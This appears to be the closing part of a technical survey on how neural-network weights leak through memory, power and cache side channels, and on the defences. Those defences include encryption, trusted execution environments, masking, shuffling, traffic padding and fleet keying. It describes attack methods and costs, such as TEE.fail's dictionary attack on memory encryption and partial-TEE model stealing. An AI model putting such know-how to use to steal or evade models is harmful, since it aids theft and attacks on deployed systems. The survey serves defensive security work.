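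An attack's strength also depends on how the attacker uses the leaked bits. After 1,500 rounds of reading VGG-11's weights, an attack using a surrogate built from every available bit reduced the target's accuracy to 63.53%, slightly less effective than an attack with no leaked bits, which reduced it to 62.08%. Using only the top bits reduced it to 58.27%. The researchers attribute this to strict limits on some weights, which hamper the surrogate's training when the attacker knows too little about the others.

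Gains also level off as the attack's success rate approaches 100%. Once 98% of adversarial examples fool the target, even the complete weights can add only two percentage points. The weights would probably help more against a target trained to resist attacks, or with a smaller perturbation budget, because an imprecise attack direction would then be more likely to fail. With the three-input classifier, for example, an attacker who knows only the encoder and one who knows everything both succeed at ε = 0.7, but only the one who knows everything succeeds at ε = 0.45.

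### Is it cheaper to query the model?

An attacker who can query the target may not need a leak. *DeepSteal* quotes a result from an earlier paper on distillation, which trains a surrogate on another model's outputs. Adversarial examples made on a surrogate with a different architecture from the target, a ResNet-18, reduced the target's accuracy to 20.47%. The attacker who knew the architecture but saw no outputs reduced it only to 62.58%. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that seeing outputs can help an attacker more than knowing the architecture.

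Querying the target directly for each image also takes little time if the attacker needs only a few adversarial examples. With almost the same budget as the memory attack, the label-only attack HopSkipJump usually needed no more than 1,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image. At the rate limit mentioned earlier, someone could attack about 27,000 images this way in 10.4 days. Spending ten days reading memory therefore makes sense mainly for an attacker who can't see the outputs, has to avoid suspicious queries or wants a very large number of adversarial examples.

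Power analysis compares even less well with buying queries. The computing bill for the unfinished extraction of ResNet-18 would buy about two million queries at the price quoted earlier, enough to attack about 2,000 images using only the labels the model returns.

Side channels most clearly save an attacker effort in recovering a model's architecture. Hu and colleagues cite work in which finding the architecture of a simple seven-layer network from its outputs took 40 days of GPU time, even with the number and types of layers known in advance. Their own method needs only a recording of the device at work, once the attacker has trained the recogniser on similar hardware. The attacker can then use the architecture to choose a better surrogate for the combined attacks described earlier, which need fewer queries. An attacker with both a probe and an account can therefore use the leak and the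 queries together, and a modest leak may be enough to keep the number of queries below the level that an operator would investigate.

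## Which protections limit what leaks?

Most protections hide one kind of information and leave another exposed. For example, encrypting a camera's memory hides the weights but not the pattern of reads and writes, which may reveal the architecture. A developer therefore has to decide which facts about a model most need hiding, and plan for an attacker learning them anyway.

### Encrypting the model

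Encryption at rest protects a model file in storage, but in most apps that protection ends when the app decrypts the model into ordinary memory.

A chip can instead keep the model encrypted in memory and decrypt each piece as it arrives. Isakov and colleagues suggest this for devices with power to spare, but add that the chip must also encrypt its intermediate results, because an attacker can use them to infer the weights. An attacker who sees the numbers going into a layer and the totals coming out can find the weights by solving a set of linear equations, as with the classifier in the first section.

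The memory traffic still has a pattern. Oblivious RAM, which disguises the addresses a program uses, hides part of that pattern. But the timing of the traffic is enough to reveal the model's layers, so the chip also has to fetch weights early or add fake reads.

Chips leak more when they take shortcuts that depend on the data. Some save effort by not storing outputs that equal zero. Suppose a neuron computes w·x + b, and an attacker who controls x sees the chip start storing the output when x passes 0.5. Then 0.5w + b = 0, so b is −0.5w. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how Hua and colleagues used such points to find the ratios between weights and constants, even though the data in memory was encrypted. Storing every zero would stop this leak, but the chip would no longer save that effort.

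### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates the decrypted model and can also produce an attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attestation as a signed statement that the TEE ran the code the customer wanted. A company can use attestations to send its weights only to machines that will protect them.

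Running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows it down, which is a drawback on edge devices. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a whole network can run up to 50 times slower inside a TEE. At that rate, a model that normally answers in 20 milliseconds would take one second, which is too long for driving a car.

Servers can use confidential GPUs, which extend the protected area to the graphics card. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell cards can encrypt data traveling between the processor and the card. This would have hidden the weights from the bus recorder in *Hermes Attack*. But the weights sit unencrypted in the card's memory, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow, and access rules keep other programs out. *GPUBreach* got around such rules on workstation cards by flipping bits in memory,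 although those cards used a different type of memory.

### Why hiding a few layers can fail

To avoid the slowdown, some developers put only part of a model in the TEE and run the rest on the graphics processor. They assume the exposed part is of little use by itself.

That assumption fails if the developer started from a public model. The attacker downloads that model, replaces the matching layers with the exposed ones and keeps the public version of whatever the TEE hides. The result is close to the private model, and a few queries can bring it closer.

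Suppose the developer fine-tuned the three-input classifier, whose weights are (2, −1, 0.5), from a public model with the weights (1.8, −0.8, −0.3). If the TEE hides only the first weight, the attacker fills in 1.8 from the public model and gets (1.8, −1, 0.5). All the signs are right, so the attack is as strong as one by somebody who knows all the weights. If the TEE hides only the third weight instead, the attacker fills in −0.3, gets that sign wrong and needs an ε above 0.6 rather than 0.43.

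Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested five partial schemes this way. Their attacker saw only labels and could make fewer than one query per 100 training images. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copies for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and how their average accuracy over twelve combinations of model and dataset compared with the average when the whole model was hidden.

| What the TEE holds | Accuracy of the copy | Average, relative to hiding everything |
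|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 times |
| ReLU layers, with the other layers disguised | 91.58% | 4.28 times |
| First four layers | 93.94% | 4.03 times |
| Last layer | 87.55% | 3.92 times |
| ReLU layers and the largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91 times |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 3.76 times |
| All weights trained on private data (TEESlice) | 31.40% | 1.23 times |
| Everything | 19.88% | 1 |

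The ratios depend on the small number of queries, since more queries would let an attacker copy even a fully hidden model better. But with the same few queries, the exposed layers gave the attacker most of the advantage of white-box access. The disguise in the second row was weak enough that the attacker could recover 95% of the disguised weights.

The schemes also hid the training data poorly. Membership inference attacks were right 58% to 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% when the TEE held the whole model.

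Hiding more layers helps, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues found no rule for how many are enough. When they hid the last layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the hidden layers had to account for 100% of the model's computation on CIFAR-10 to match the protection of a fully hidden model, but only 39.44% on two other datasets. A developer would have to run the attacks on each new model to find out how many layers to hide.

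The TEESlice paper attributes the leaks in earlier partial schemes to training the whole model on private data before dividing it, which leaves private information in every layer. TEESlice divides the model first. It leaves a public model unchanged, attaches small private pieces called slices and trains only the slices. A pruning step removes as many slices as it can without losing accuracy. The TEE then holds every part trained on private data, while the graphics processor runs the public layers, which anyone could download. The paper reports less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial schemes and no loss of accuracy.

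Their claim that the protection is equal to hiding the whole model holds for membership inference, where the attacker did no better than guessing. But copies of TEESlice models were more accurate than copies of fully hidden ones in eight of the twelve tests. TEESlice also doesn't stop an attacker from building adversarial examples from the public layers, using the feature-matching attack from the previous section.

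### Physical attacks on server TEEs

*No Privacy Left Outside* assumes that the TEE is secure. In 2025, two groups showed that they could break the TEEs in current servers with cheap hardware. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros. The interposer alters electrical signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach protected data through the unprotected address. KU Leuven reports that the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. Intel and AMD had issued firmware fixes for an earlier attack of this kind, but Battering RAM defeats them by creating the second address while the machine is running, according to *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk at TU Graz.

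The other attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), passively observes memory traffic. The researchers built an interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They exploited deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. An attacker who learns that 0 appears as 7F and 1 as C2 at a given address can read later bits there without decrypting them. The researchers used such a dictionary to follow a signing program's table lookups and recover one of Intel's attestation keys. They needed control of the server's operating system as well as the interposer.

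With that key, an attacker can sign an attestation for a machine that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A company that relied on these checks could send its weights to a machine whose owner can read everything on it, giving that owner white-box access. Attackers can also extract weights more directly, from ciphertext. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that did this.

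AMD and Intel don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer server processors, but this mode is meant for attacks that redirect memory, and the TEE.fail attack only reads it.

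The exclusion is defensible for a guarded data centre, but less so for services that use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to gain access. The exclusion is also less defensible for phones and cameras, because their owners can open them at any time.

Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to keep working because Intel has told them that it can't change the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Some services have since started to check that a server is in a secure location, or to accept only listed processors. Both measures require customers to trust the data centre, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

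### Masking, shuffling and noise

Correlation power analysis works because a chip's signal depends on the weights it handles. Masking breaks this link by splitting each secret value into random shares. For example, a chip whose numbers wrap around at 256 might hold a secret weight of 83. Before each run, the chip picks a random number, say 200, and stores 200 and 139, which add up to 339 and wrap around to 83. Each share is equally likely to be any number, so the signal from one share alone reveals nothing about the weight. If the input is 2, the chip multiplies both shares by 2 and gets 144 and 22 after wrapping, which add up to 166, the same as 2 × 83.

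Splitting each value into two shares doubles the number of multiplications. ReLU adds more overhead, because its output depends on whether the total is positive, which can't be determined from either share alone. Floating-point numbers are harder to mask because they don't wrap around, so the chip can't split them into evenly random shares this way. One masked accelerator that Mohammadi and colleagues cite uses fixed-point numbers instead.

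An attacker can defeat masking by combining signals from both shares. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and the shares are equal if it is 0 and different if it is 1. Neither share reveals the bit, but an attacker who measures both can check whether the two signals tend to be high together. Horvath and colleagues note that such higher-order attacks are well known in cryptography. The attacker needs more traces because there is noise in two measurements rather than one. Adding more shares further increases the number of traces needed, but also makes the chip slower.

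Added noise hides the signal without changing the calculation. One design generates the noise with a ring oscillator, a circuit that switches constantly. When the noise is already much larger than the signal, doubling the noise halves the correlation, so the attacker needs four times as many traces. Added noise helps most when the signal is already weak. Even modest noise greatly slowed the attacks that Qaiss and colleagues simulated, but an attacker with enough time can average the noise away.

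Shuffling changes the order of the calculations on every run. If a layer has 100 neurons in random order, the neuron the attacker wants is calculated at a given moment in only one trace out of 100, on average. The correlation falls to a hundredth, and the attack needs 10,000 times as many traces. An attacker can recover much of the lost signal by adding up the measurements from all 100 moments. The sum always includes the right neuron and has only ten times as much noise, so the attack needs about 100 times as many traces as it would without shuffling. Horvath and colleagues used a similar method in *Kraken*, where the graphics card's scheduler varied the timing by itself. They gathered the scattered signal by averaging over three to five clock cycles.

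Mohammadi and colleagues compare the overhead of these defences only in general terms. They list higher latency and moderately higher power use for masking, lower throughput for shuffling, and higher power use for noise. None of the three reliably hides the architecture, because a large layer still takes longer than a small one. Hiding this difference requires dummy operations, which take extra time and energy.

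Metal shielding protects against an attacker with an antenna across the room, but it does little against one who has the device on a bench and can take the shield off.

### Separating customers on shared machines

A customer who rents a whole server shares no cache with other customers, but pays for hardware that may sit idle. Cache partitioning, which reserves part of the cache for each customer, is cheaper. It stops one customer's programs from pushing out another's data, but it leaves each customer with less cache, which slows programs that need more.

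The processor can also keep changing where data goes in the cache, or the model's software can add decoy reads. Detectors instead monitor the cache for the unusual activity an attack causes. Mohammadi and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly developed these detectors for attacks on ciphers.

Separating customers on a chip doesn't stop leaks through the parts they still share. Cloud companies can divide one Nvidia graphics card into MIG partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) describes how a spy in one partition can learn about programs in another on a GH200, a chip that combines a processor with a graphics card. This happens through a feature that automatically moves data between the processor's memory and the graphics card's memory. The leak even exposed customers who ran nothing on the graphics card.

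### Disguising language-model traffic

Padding hides the length of each token that a chat service sends. Padding each of the three packets in the earlier example to 32 bytes makes them the same size and increases traffic by about 30%. An eavesdropper can still see the number of packets and their timing.

Random padding is weaker than padding every packet to a fixed size. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each of 400 packets. The padding totals about 6,200 bytes, but this typically varies by only about 185 bytes from one answer to the next. An eavesdropper can subtract the average and get a good estimate of the answer's length.

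Batching sends several tokens in one packet, so an eavesdropper sees only their combined length. At 50 tokens a second, batches of ten make the reader wait a fifth of a second for each batch. *Whisper Leak* still recognised topics in the traffic of services that batch, so batching works better with padding.

Giving each customer a separate prompt cache stops customers from using response times to learn what others have asked. The service then has to process an opening shared by many prompts again for each customer, which takes more computing time. If a clinic's patients all use the model through the clinic's account, a separate cache for each account still lets one patient test what another has asked.

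### Protecting a fleet

A manufacturer can encrypt the model with a different key for every device, so that a key from one device opens only that device's file. But if all the files contain the same weights, an attacker needs to open only one to get them. Chuang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key in their TEEs. They extracted a different key from one machine and used it to get the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

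The manufacturer can also give each device slightly different weights, so an attack prepared on one is less likely to work on the others. Earlier results suggest that small differences don't help much. The personalised CIFAR-10 models that Kim and colleagues tested were less accurate than the shared one, and insiders could still fool them most of the time. Larger differences should protect better, but every variant needs its own training and testing.

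After a break-in, key revocation stops a device from receiving new models because servers no longer accept its key, but the attacker keeps the model they already have. The manufacturer also has to know which key leaked, which is hard to tell from a forged attestation because its signature is valid. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that had Intel's fully trusted status.

### Limiting the harm after a leak

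Many protections stop mattering once an attacker has the weights. The table shows what each protection is still worth.

| Protection | Reduces leakage | Reduces harm once the weights are out |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and TEEs | Yes | No |
| Masking, shuffling and noise | Yes, by raising the number of traces | No |
| Query limits | Yes, for extraction through queries | Only against attacks that still need the live system |
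| Different weights on each device | No | Somewhat, if the differences are large |
| Key revocation | Only for future models | No |
| Adversarial training | No | Yes |
| A second check by a different, hidden model | No | Yes, until that model leaks |
| Replacing the weights | No | Partly, because old attacks may transfer |
| Watermarking | No | Only for disputes over ownership |

Replacing leaked weights protects a model less than changing a leaked password protects an account. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of a network still fooled the original fairly often, so attacks prepared on the leaked version might work about as often on a newly trained replacement.

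A watermark is a signature that the developer hides in the weights or in the model's responses to secret inputs. It can help prove that a competitor's product is a stolen copy, but an attacker who wants to fool the model can ignore it. Mohammadi and colleagues add that few researchers have tested watermarks against side-channel attacks.

### Is secrecy a real defence?

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues apply to machine learning, a model is insecure if its resistance to attack depends on keeping its weights secret. The owner may also never learn that someone has obtained the weights.

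The argument for secrecy is that developers can use it now. Attackers can still fool even the best classifiers on RobustBench, and a company that needs a camera today can't wait for a robust model, but it can make attacks harder by hiding the model it has. Zhang, Gong and colleagues aim to do this by reducing white-box attacks to black-box ones, where the attacker sees only labels. They estimate that stealing a model then takes tens of thousands of queries instead of almost none.

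The two sides are partly talking about different attacks. In defending against model theft, the goal is to keep the weights secret. Kerckhoffs' principle applies to evasion, where hiding the weights may conceal a weakness without removing it.

Hiding the weights does almost nothing to prevent evasion attacks on an undefended classifier if the attacker can see its scores, because Square Attack needs so few queries. Hiding them helps much more when the attacker can't query the target, or sees only labels and needs a particular wrong answer. In the *DeepSteal* tests on ResNet-18, for example, most attacks failed when the attacker had neither weights nor outputs.

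A protection that makes extracting a model expensive is a weaker deterrent when the resulting attack works on a whole fleet of devices. If extraction costs $10,000 and the attack works on 100,000 cameras, the attacker pays ten cents per camera.

Secrecy is therefore a reasonable second line of defence, but a bad basis for claiming that a model is robust. A developer can test the model against an attacker with full knowledge of it and publish the result, which still applies if the weights leak. The developer can then estimate separately how much more time and money an attacker needs when the weights are hidden.
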